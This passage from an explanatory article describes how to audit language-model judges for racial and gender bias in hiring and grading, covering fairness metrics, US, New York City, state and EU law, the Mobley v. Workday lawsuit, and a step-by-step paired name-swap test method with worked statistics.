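| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Group B selected | 250 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
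| Impact ratio | 0.83 (passes) | 0.67 (fails) |
| Group B selected under group A names | 330 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Cost of the original names | 8 points | 0 points |

No employer could defend the first model's fault, but the second model may be applying either a sensible requirement or a needless one, and swapping names cannot show which. A name swap also cannot detect a penalty for a dialect or a women's college, because it leaves those details unchanged. An auditor can change them too, but changing the college may also change the applicant's qualifications.

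### Score gaps between people of equal ability

If the auditor knows who can do the work, it is possible to compare only those people. In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a standard they called equal opportunity, under which qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group:

P(selected | qualified, group A) = P(selected | qualified, group B)

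Here P means probability, and the conditions after the bar define whom to count. Suppose 350 of the second employer's applicants from group A are qualified, and 230 from group B. If the model selects 280 and 184 of them, it selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and meets the standard, even though it fails the four-fifths rule. A judge who selected exactly the qualified applicants would also fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.66. A stricter version of the standard, equalized odds, also requires equal selection rates among the unqualified. The second employer would narrowly fail it, because the model selects 20 of 650 unqualified applicants from group A (3.1%) and 16 of 770 from group B (2.1%).

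Test developers have long used a similar idea, called differential item functioning. They match test takers on ability, usually by their score on the whole test, and check whether one group does worse on a particular question than equally able people from another. A common statistic combines the comparisons across ability bands:

common odds ratio = Σ(a × d ÷ n) ÷ Σ(b × c ÷ n)

In each band, a and b are the numbers of students in the first group who pass and fail, c and d are the same numbers for the second group, and n is the total number of students in the band. Σ means the sum over all bands. If 40 of 100 weaker students pass in the first group and 30 of 100 in the second, and 80 of 100 stronger students pass in the first group and 72 of 100 in the second, the ratio is 1.56. Students in the first group then have about one and a half times the odds of passing of equally able students in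 the second. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

For an essay score, the equivalent is the average score gap between groups among students with the same agreed mark. This comparison revealed Judge 1's bias in the table of five essays at the start.

All these measures compare the model with a standard that may itself be biased. If human markers gave lower-caste children lower scores for the same work, as in Hanna and Linden's experiment, a model that copied those scores exactly would show no gap on these measures. Employers have a further problem, because they learn how well people perform only after hiring them.

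### Separating the paths from group to score

When groups differ in both qualifications and names, an auditor may want to know how much each contributes to a gap in scores. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) divides the gap into three parts. Gender can affect a score through qualifications, which the paper defines as education and years of experience. It can also affect a score through proxies, such as names and addresses, which reveal a person's group without measuring ability. The paper calls the rest the direct effect.

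Write S(gender, qualifications, proxies) for the average score in an imagined population, with m for men and w for women. S(m, w, w) is then the average score of men who have the qualifications, names and addresses they would have had as women. The effects, in slightly simplified notation, are these:

| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total | S(m, m, m) − S(w, w, w) |
| Direct | S(m, w, w) − S(w, w, w) |
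| Through qualifications | ½[S(m, m, m) − S(m, w, m)] + ½[S(m, m, w) − S(m, w, w)] |
| Through proxies | ½[S(m, m, m) − S(m, m, w)] + ½[S(m, w, m) − S(m, w, w)] |

The last two formulas average two comparisons because the value of an extra year's experience may depend on the candidate's name. The last three effects add up to the total effect. If men gain two points through qualifications and one through proxies but lose three directly, the total effect is zero, and an auditor who compared only average scores would find no difference.

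Nobody can observe a man with the resume he would have had as a woman, so researchers have to estimate these quantities from data in which group, qualifications and names are correlated as they are in life. Real resumes rarely record race or gender, and assigning names at random breaks those correlations. Yu and colleagues therefore used US population surveys and name records to generate 60,884 resumes for five occupations. Four language models and four models that can read images scored each resume's fit for the job from 0 to 100. The combinations of model, occupation, resume format and trait (gender or race) gave 120 cases.

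In 53 cases, the model's scores reflected both qualifications and proxies. In six cases, opposing effects canceled out, so a simple comparison of outcomes would have missed these effects in 5% of cases. In another six, the gap came from qualifications alone, which an employer might be able to defend. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the resume did not state the applicant's group, and concluded that models infer the group and use it. But a model that reads only the resume can respond to gender only through something written there, such as the first name, and an effect through the name should count as a proxy effect. So the direct effect probably includes influences of the text that the estimates missed. Yu and colleagues grouped the values of variables that had many categories,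 which would leave part of a name's influence unexplained. It is safer to add the direct and proxy effects and treat the sum as the part of the gap that measured qualifications don't explain.

The method also lacks a planted control, a disparity of known size that an auditor inserts to check that the audit can detect it. Yu and colleagues suggest that future work build models with a known bias. Someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification. Years of experience may reflect earlier discrimination. French recruiters seem to have recognized this when they made allowances for minority applicants' unemployment.

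### US federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It covers disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of their group, and disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a group, regardless of intent. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, according to SHRM.

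In a disparate-impact case, applicants must first show that a practice caused a disparity, usually with the impact ratio and tests of statistical significance. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Path-specific effects help the employer's defense by showing how much of a gap runs through qualifications, but the employer must still prove that those qualifications matter for the job.

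A name swap fits disparate treatment better, because the same file gets a lower score under another name. Courts have not settled how intent applies to a language model. Employers also can't fix a poor ratio by adding points to one group's scores, because the statute has banned adjusting employment test results, or using different cutoffs, based on race or sex since 1991.

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to stop using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms, and later directed its staff to close pending complaints that alleged only disparate impact, as Mondaq reports.

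On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. It named the Uniform Guidelines among the faulty interpretations. According to the Justice Department's summary, the EEOC's approach pressured employers to discriminate by race, because they could be liable for unequal results regardless of their intent.

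The office wants applicants to bear more of the burden. According to the National Law Review, they would have to find an alternative that meets the employer's needs equally well, including on cost, and the office would presume that some requirements, such as blind auditions, are job-related. The office's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer whom SHRM interviewed, called it a significant shift in the government's position rather than a change in the statute.

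The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which include the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the proposal to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

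The EEOC has also proposed to end the annual reports in which private employers with 100 or more workers count their workers by race and sex, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. Those reports help investigators decide where to look, but they cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and many states recognize such cases under their own laws. An employer who stopped calculating impact ratios because the federal government is pulling back would be taking a considerable risk.

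### New York City's bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is one of the few laws that prescribe a formula. It bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

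The city's rules require impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses ordinary selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces them with scoring rates:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the overall median ÷ members of the group assessed

The median is the middle score, so this method treats the top half of applicants as successful. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the audit could show equal scoring rates, and so a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though the employer interviews nobody from one group.

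The rules also let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, which can hide bias. Suppose one employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while another's selects 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each tool has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an overall bias audit and still screen out particular groups.

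The required audit does not include a name swap or a comparison of equally qualified people. It leaves out age and disability, and an auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It also has no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and still comply fully, though the published figure might help applicants sue under a different law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city agency responsible for enforcing Local Law 144 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor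 posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The law's scope makes that problem worse. It covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer who gives the score no more weight than other factors can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and applicants have little way to check. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

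### California, Illinois and Colorado

California and Illinois regulate discriminatory outcomes but don't specify how to measure them. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to hiring software. They don't require bias testing, but they make it relevant to a legal claim or defense, including how recent and thorough it was, what it found and how the employer responded. A careless test could therefore do little for an employer's defense, and ignoring a problem that a test found could weaken it. Employers must also keep the data for four years.

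Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. An auditor would check the first rule by comparing outcomes across groups. To check the second, the auditor could change only the address on a file, or estimate the path-specific effect through the address. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. Under a separate Illinois law, employers who rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose whom to meet in person must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't advance. Those figures are enough to calculate an impact ratio.

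Colorado went furthest but has since scaled back its law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to carry out impact assessments. A federal court blocked the act in April 2026, two months before it was due to take effect (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May, the state replaced it with a law that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

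Colorado's new law requires no fairness measure. Companies must tell people about automated decisions on matters such as jobs and education, and people who receive an adverse decision may correct wrong personal information and sometimes obtain a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and many industries are exempt, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge from the AI company xAI delays it. The right to correct errors does little for an applicant whom the model marks down on accurate information.

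### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to filter applications or evaluate candidates, or if schools and universities use them to decide admissions or evaluate learning. An LLM judge that ranks resumes or marks exams would normally qualify.

Companies that develop high-risk systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also keep technical documentation that includes the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The Act doesn't specify a metric or a threshold, so a developer could choose an impact ratio, a name swap or a comparison of error rates. Auditors often lack data on ethnicity, and the Act lets developers process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Employers and schools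 that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, and must tell the people affected that the system is in use.

None of these duties applies yet. EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay them, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The amendment came into force in July and moved the date for hiring and education systems to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Employers cannot ignore a biased tool in the meantime, because older EU directives already ban indirect discrimination in employment, a concept similar to disparate impact.

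### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software is against a vendor, Workday, rather than an employer. Many large companies use Workday's software to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He says that companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

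Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to Akin, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue his age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants because they had all allegedly faced the same recommendation system. Sellers reports that court filings indicate companies used Workday's tools to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

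Workday then argued that the relevant part of the federal age-discrimination law protects employees but not applicants. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive. On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the end of the case, according to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Her June 22 ruling widened Workday's potential liability. She held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not its customer is liable. She dismissed a claim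 of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies discriminating and told Reuters that its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A name swap could test that statement for race or sex, but it would not show how employment gaps affect scores. To find that out, an auditor would need to compare equally able applicants with and without a gap, or estimate how much of the difference in scores between applicants with and without disabilities is due to gaps. New York City's required audit does not cover disability or age.

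The plaintiffs will have to produce much of this evidence themselves. Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data the plaintiffs wanted, as Law360 reported on June 1. Because a company that advertises its bias testing can sometimes withhold the results from people suing it, applicants and employers have good reason to prefer audits that the vendor has agreed in advance to publish.

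### Schools and peer review

US schools face less federal pressure to measure disparities than they did a year ago. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 and now objects to a policy that hurts one group of students more than others only if the school meant to discriminate. A school whose scoring engine gave one group lower marks would no longer break the department's rules on that ground alone. Testing organizations still have a professional reason to look for differential item functioning, because a score that means different things for different students is a poor measure of what they know.

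Scholarly peer review appears to have no comparable law. New York City's audit requirement covers employment decisions, and the EU's list of high-risk systems does not mention journals or conferences. ICML and ICLR policies address whether reviewers may use an LLM and whether they must disclose it, so organizers have to choose their own test for bias. An impact ratio would be hard to interpret in peer review, because acceptance rates may differ between universities for good reasons and there is no agreed measure of a paper's quality. Changing the names on the same paper avoids both problems.

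## How to run a paired test

Before changing the names and comparing the verdicts, an auditor has to choose the prompt, the files, the names and the number of pairs. Two hiring studies made opposite choices at several of these steps. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, edited real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and had eight language models rate them. They extended the study to eleven models in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, made up applicants for entry-level jobs and asked models for a yes or a no. The same steps work for an essay with a student's name or a paper with an author's affiliation.

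### 1. Fix the decision, the prompt and the model

The audit should test the decision the institution actually makes, so the auditor starts by writing down what goes into the model, what comes out and what happens next. In the Texas study, each model received a job description, a resume and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. It summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated their professionalism, experience and fit, and then gave an overall hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Gaebler and colleagues analyzed only the recommendation. They asked for the rest because models often give better answers when they write out their reasoning first.

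The auditor also needs the exact version of the model. A product name such as GPT-4o can cover several versions, and the vendor may replace one with another without changing the name. Gaebler and colleagues therefore listed dated versions, such as the GPT-4 preview of January 25, 2024.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same input. Gao and colleagues used zero, so they needed only one run per file. Gaebler and colleagues kept each vendor's default, which adds noise but is closer to how many customers use the models. An auditor working for an employer should copy the employer's settings, even if that means more runs. Gao and colleagues also turned off the hidden reasoning of newer OpenAI models to get one-word answers. That makes the models easier to compare, but an employer who leaves the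 reasoning on may get different verdicts.

Outside auditors usually don't know the prompt, so they should test several plausible ones. Gaebler and colleagues got four rewordings by having GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back, which turned "teacher" into "educator" and "fit" into "suitability". They also tried leaving out the written summary, adding an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, and moving the job from a diverse Texas school district to a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was responding to the district's diversity. The gaps between groups changed only modestly. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5, and another model might be more sensitive to wording.

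### 2. Choose real or synthetic files

Real applications have the range of quality, odd formatting and incidental detail found in those an LLM judge will evaluate in use. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 real applications through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a resume and a video interview.

The disadvantage of real files is that they are full of clues about the applicant. A women's college on a resume headed "Mr." would contradict the new name. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, addresses, titles and pronouns, along with any mention of a husband or wife, motherhood or fatherhood, or ethnic background. They replaced each college with one of three Texas universities with similar rankings and large, diverse student bodies. Some clues, such as dialect, can survive this editing. Real files also contain private information, so the auditor needs permission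 to send them to a model's vendor and usually can't publish them.

Synthetic files avoid these problems. Gao and colleagues took 6,007 real job postings and generated applicants with schools, grades and past employers to suit each posting's location and industry. Anyone could rerun such a test without exposing a real person. But the models received only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, with no description of the work, and a short profile of each applicant instead of a resume. A name might count for more when a model has so little other information.

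An employer auditing its own system should use real files if it can protect them. Synthetic files are better for comparing many models in public, where other people must be able to check the result.

Enough of the files should be near the cutoff, because a file can't produce a discordant pair if the model would make the same decision under any name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues tested, accepted 91% of their applicants, so names could make little difference. An auditor can add borderline files to make the test more sensitive, but the gap will then be larger than it is among all applicants, so the audit report should give both figures.

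### 3. Choose identity signals and check how the model reads them

Most hiring audits signal race with names, and researchers have often picked the names with little evidence. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 correspondence experiments since 1970 that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. He then asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with different names. When a typically Black first name came with a typically Black surname, they identified the name as Black 82.5% of the time, compared with 66.5% when the surname was typically white.

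An audit will understate bias if the judge misreads the names. Suppose a judge selects applicants with recognizably Black names three percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, but treats a third of the audit's Black names like white names because it doesn't recognize them as Black. The measured gap will be two points instead of three, and detecting it will take more than twice as many pairs. Gaddis describes three experiments from around the same time that tested for racial discrimination in hiring. One of them paired ordinary first names with Black surnames and found no discrimination. He suggests that the choice of names may help explain why its result differed from the other two.

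The names most recognizable as Black also suggest class. In New York's birth records, about 92% of boys named DaQuan and of boys named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. Gaddis sorted his Black names by the education of the mothers who chose them. People recognized names from the least educated quarter as Black 91.8% of the time, and names from the most educated quarter 59.5% of the time. An auditor who picks only names that everybody recognizes as Black will therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer family.

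Stating an applicant's education doesn't fully remove the social class signal in a name. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, collected judgments of 1,000 names from 11,530 people. On average, people guessed that someone with a Black or Hispanic name had less education and a lower income than someone with a white or Asian name. When told that the person had a degree from a public university, they still placed Black names in a lower social class than white ones, and an Ivy League degree only narrowed the difference.

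Names can suggest foreignness too. Americans tend to think that someone with a Hispanic name is less likely to be a US citizen, and that an Asian American with an English first name is more likely to be a citizen than one with an Asian first name. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an auditor can use them to find names that differ in race but are similar in other respects.

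Whether to remove these extra signals depends on what the auditor wants to know. An employer who wants to know how its judge treats applicants like Lakisha should leave them in, because she loses the interview even if the judge marks her down because her name suggests poverty. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of race should match the names on class, though Crabtree and colleagues point out that this assumes beliefs about race don't cause beliefs about class. Matching may also weaken the racial signal, since people recognize names like Jabari as Black less often. A good compromise is to include both kinds of name and report their results separately. If the judge penalizes DaQuan but not Jabari, the auditor should check whether it recognizes Jabari as a Black name before attributing the difference to class.

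All these ratings came from people, and a model may read names differently. Gaebler and colleagues therefore showed each model the edited applications and asked only for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Some weaker models refused to answer or produced nonsense. The auditor should ask this question in a separate conversation, so it can't affect the score.

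To find names that strongly signal race and gender, Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a model to predict both traits from a name, and kept the 20 most distinctive names for each group. They note in their *Supplemental Material* that using real full names also avoids unlikely combinations, such as a first name from one Asian ethnicity with a surname from another. But most people don't have such distinctive names. According to Gaddis, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name more common among Black families than white ones. A gap found with distinctive names may therefore overstate the gap for everyone else in the group.

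### 4. Give every file every identity

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and two genders, for a total of 6,408 versions. Because each application appeared once under every identity, no group could end up with weaker applications.

Within each group, the auditor should assign names to files at random. Otherwise, one name might always appear on the strongest applications. Everything except the name should stay the same across versions, including any replacement college.

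The alternative is to give each file a single identity at random, as Hanna and Linden did with exam papers in India. With a model, this design wastes information because some of the difference between groups will come from differences between the files. It makes sense only when each verdict is expensive, as it could be for a review system with many stages.

Testing combinations of race and gender shows patterns that a test of race alone would miss. If a judge favors white men over Black men, and Black women over white women by the same amount, its average racial gap is zero. An auditor in New York City would also need figures for these combined groups.

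### 5. Choose a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking

Ratings contain the most information. If a different name lowers an applicant's score from 4.6 to 4.2, the ratings show the change even when both scores pass. A yes-or-no verdict shows the change only if the score crosses the cutoff, but the verdict is what matters to the applicant and usually what matters legally.

If the judge produces ratings in normal use, the auditor can record them and apply the employer's cutoff afterward to get both measures. In the Texas study, the gaps in ratings led to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, which were largest at the strictest cutoffs. If the judge normally answers yes or no, the auditor should not ask it for a rating, because the model may weigh an application differently when the question changes.

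Some employers have a model rank a batch of applicants and interview the top few. To test this, the auditor puts the same file into the same batch under each name in turn and compares its position. This is realistic, but the result depends on who else is in the batch and sometimes on the order the model reads them in, so the auditor needs many different batches in shuffled order. Moving one applicant up the ranking moves another down, so the auditor has to count each batch as one observation. Two versions of the same file should never appear in the same batch, because no employer receives applications that are identical except for the name, and the model might recognize the test.

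### 6. Decide how many pairs to run

The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. Even small gaps can matter. If a system screens 100,000 applicants from one group, a gap of one percentage point keeps 1,000 of them out of the next round.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the auditor also needs to know what share of pairs will be discordant. A pilot run of a few hundred pairs gives a rough figure. A standard formula, which Connor published in 1987, then gives the number of pairs:

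number of pairs = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

Here d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap to detect, both as decimals. The 1.96 means that a fair judge would fail the test 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

With 5% of pairs discordant and a gap of one percentage point, d is 0.05 and g is 0.01. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.2236, or 0.438, and the second is 0.84 × 0.2234, or 0.188. Their sum is 0.626. Squaring it gives 0.392, and dividing that by g², or 0.0001, gives about 3,900 pairs. Statistical software, such as Stata's *power pairedproportions* command, can do the same calculation.

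| Share of pairs that are discordant | Pairs to detect a 0.5-point gap | 1-point gap | 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6,300 | 1,600 | 390 |
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 980 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs. A noisier judge also needs more, because it produces more discordant pairs.

Ratings usually need fewer pairs. In early trials, Gaebler and colleagues found that a model's ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on the five-point scale. If half a point is the standard deviation, the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and roughly 390 pairs would be enough to detect an average gap of 0.1 points. They had well over that number, with 801 applications in eight versions each. An auditor would need more pairs if names affected some files much more than others.

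Running the same file many times reduces noise but can't replace testing new files. After a thousand runs on 50 resumes, the auditor would know very precisely how the judge treats those 50 people but little about how it would treat others.

### 7. Register the main test in advance

Before the full run, the auditor should write a dated plan and post it where nobody can alter it, such as the Open Science Framework's public registry. The plan should state the main comparison, the prompt and model version, the files and names, the number of pairs, and how the auditor will analyze the results. Anything else the auditor tries can go in the audit report, labeled as exploratory.

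Registration is more important with models than with recruiters because tests on models are easier to rerun. An auditor who tries 20 prompts on a perfectly fair judge has about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap, if the tests are independent. A vendor can also try prompts until a gap disappears. Even honest researchers can leave doubts if they don't publish a plan, as happened with the *Functional Ecology* trial.

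The plan should also cover answers that the software can't read. In the Texas study, most models almost always gave a usable rating, but Mixtral 8x7B failed to do so in 25.7% of cases. It failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. If the employer's system rejects any applicant who has no score, the auditor should count each failure as a rejection, because dropping those cases, as auditors often do, would hide a difference in treatment.

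### 8. Analyze the results by pairs

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gao and colleagues got these results from 24,024 pairs of identical applicants:

| Who the model would call back | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the applicant with the white name | 953 |
| Only the applicant with the Black name | 443 |
| Both or neither | 22,628 |

These counts give the gap:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

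This gap means that the model rejected applicants with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with white names. It looks small as a share of callbacks because the model called back about 91% of all applicants.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If names made no difference, the 1,396 discordant pairs would split like coin tosses, with about 698 in each direction. Chance alone would rarely push either count more than 37 away from that, and 953 is 255 away. The test summarizes the imbalance in one number:

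McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

b and c are the two discordant counts. Here the statistic is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. If the judge were fair, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a credible explanation.

Subtracting 1, called a continuity correction, makes the test more cautious. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows that the corrected version is considerably worse than the plain one at detecting real differences, so auditors with small samples should leave the correction out. With this many pairs, the correction makes no practical difference, since the plain version also gives 186.

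Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak applicants, which is much larger than the effect of a name. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared only the two callback rates would need nearly three times as many applicants to get the same precision.

The basic test assumes that every pair is independent, but Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs. If something about a posting made names matter more, all four pairs might differ in the same direction, and the test would count one piece of evidence four times. So they treated each posting as a cluster. They drew 2,000 random samples of whole postings and recalculated the gap each time, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points. Ignoring the clusters gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering did not matter here. It could matter much more in a test that makes many versions of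 a few files, which is why Gaebler and colleagues clustered their results by the original application.

Pairs that share a name also form a cluster. Thousands of pairs may use the same few dozen names, so one unusual name could produce much of the gap. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their analysis with a separate effect for each name, and their estimates hardly changed.

Testing several models or groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, so an auditor must use a stricter threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, so the threshold became 0.05 ÷ 14, or 0.0036. Two models had gaps with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, which would be significant in a single test but not after the correction. (A p-value is the probability that a fair judge would produce a gap at least that large by chance.)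 The correction also makes real bias easier to miss, which is another reason to register one main test that needs no correction.

The audit report should give the gap with its confidence interval, the two discordant counts and the total number of pairs. "No significant difference" means little without them. With 200 pairs, 5% of them discordant, the interval would extend about three percentage points on either side of the estimate. An audit that found no gap therefore could not rule out a gap larger than the one in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

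### What is easier and harder than with recruiters

Researchers who send several applications to one employer have to disguise them, but the same model can judge both versions undisguised because it keeps no memory between conversations unless someone turns that feature on. Repeats are limited only by the budget, and results arrive in hours rather than the 30 days allowed for employers to respond in the study by Kline and colleagues. Auditing a model also avoids the need to deceive employers and take up their time with fictitious applicants, as Kline and colleagues did.

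It is harder to generalize from a test of one model than from a test of many companies. Kline and colleagues tested 108 companies and could describe how discrimination varied among them. The 24,024 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo describe only that model, and adding pairs would narrow the confidence interval without showing how another model behaves. Testing more models helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

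The judge may also change soon after the audit. Gao and colleagues found that the gap in favor of white names in an earlier OpenAI model had reversed in one from 2024 and was close to zero in one from 2026. An employer relying on an audit of the earliest model would have been wrong about both later ones. Employers should keep the files, names and code from each audit so they can repeat it before switching to a new version, while the old one is still available for comparison.

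## How a paired test can mislead

An auditor can follow all of these steps and still be misled. The test may create a gap the names didn't cause or hide one they did, and a correct result may not apply to the product an employer uses. Many of these errors are instrument effects, which are differences in verdicts caused by how the auditor asks the question.

### When the format changes the answer

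Published audits disagree about whether language models favor or penalize minority applicants, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026) argues in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs and combined them with names that signal four races and two genders. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

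The models rated appeals with Black, Hispanic and Asian names 0.05 to 0.09 points above those with white names. In the rankings, however, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white ones. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, which could be chance, and Black claimants showed no gap. So the order clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, whose advantage in the ratings was barely significant. The reason for the need mattered far more than race. When dividing the money, the models gave people whose trouble had an outside cause $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it.

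Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need care most urgently). They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In each field, they combined each of 12 nameless profiles with 40 names. The models rated every application from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or a no, and ranked applications in sets of four.

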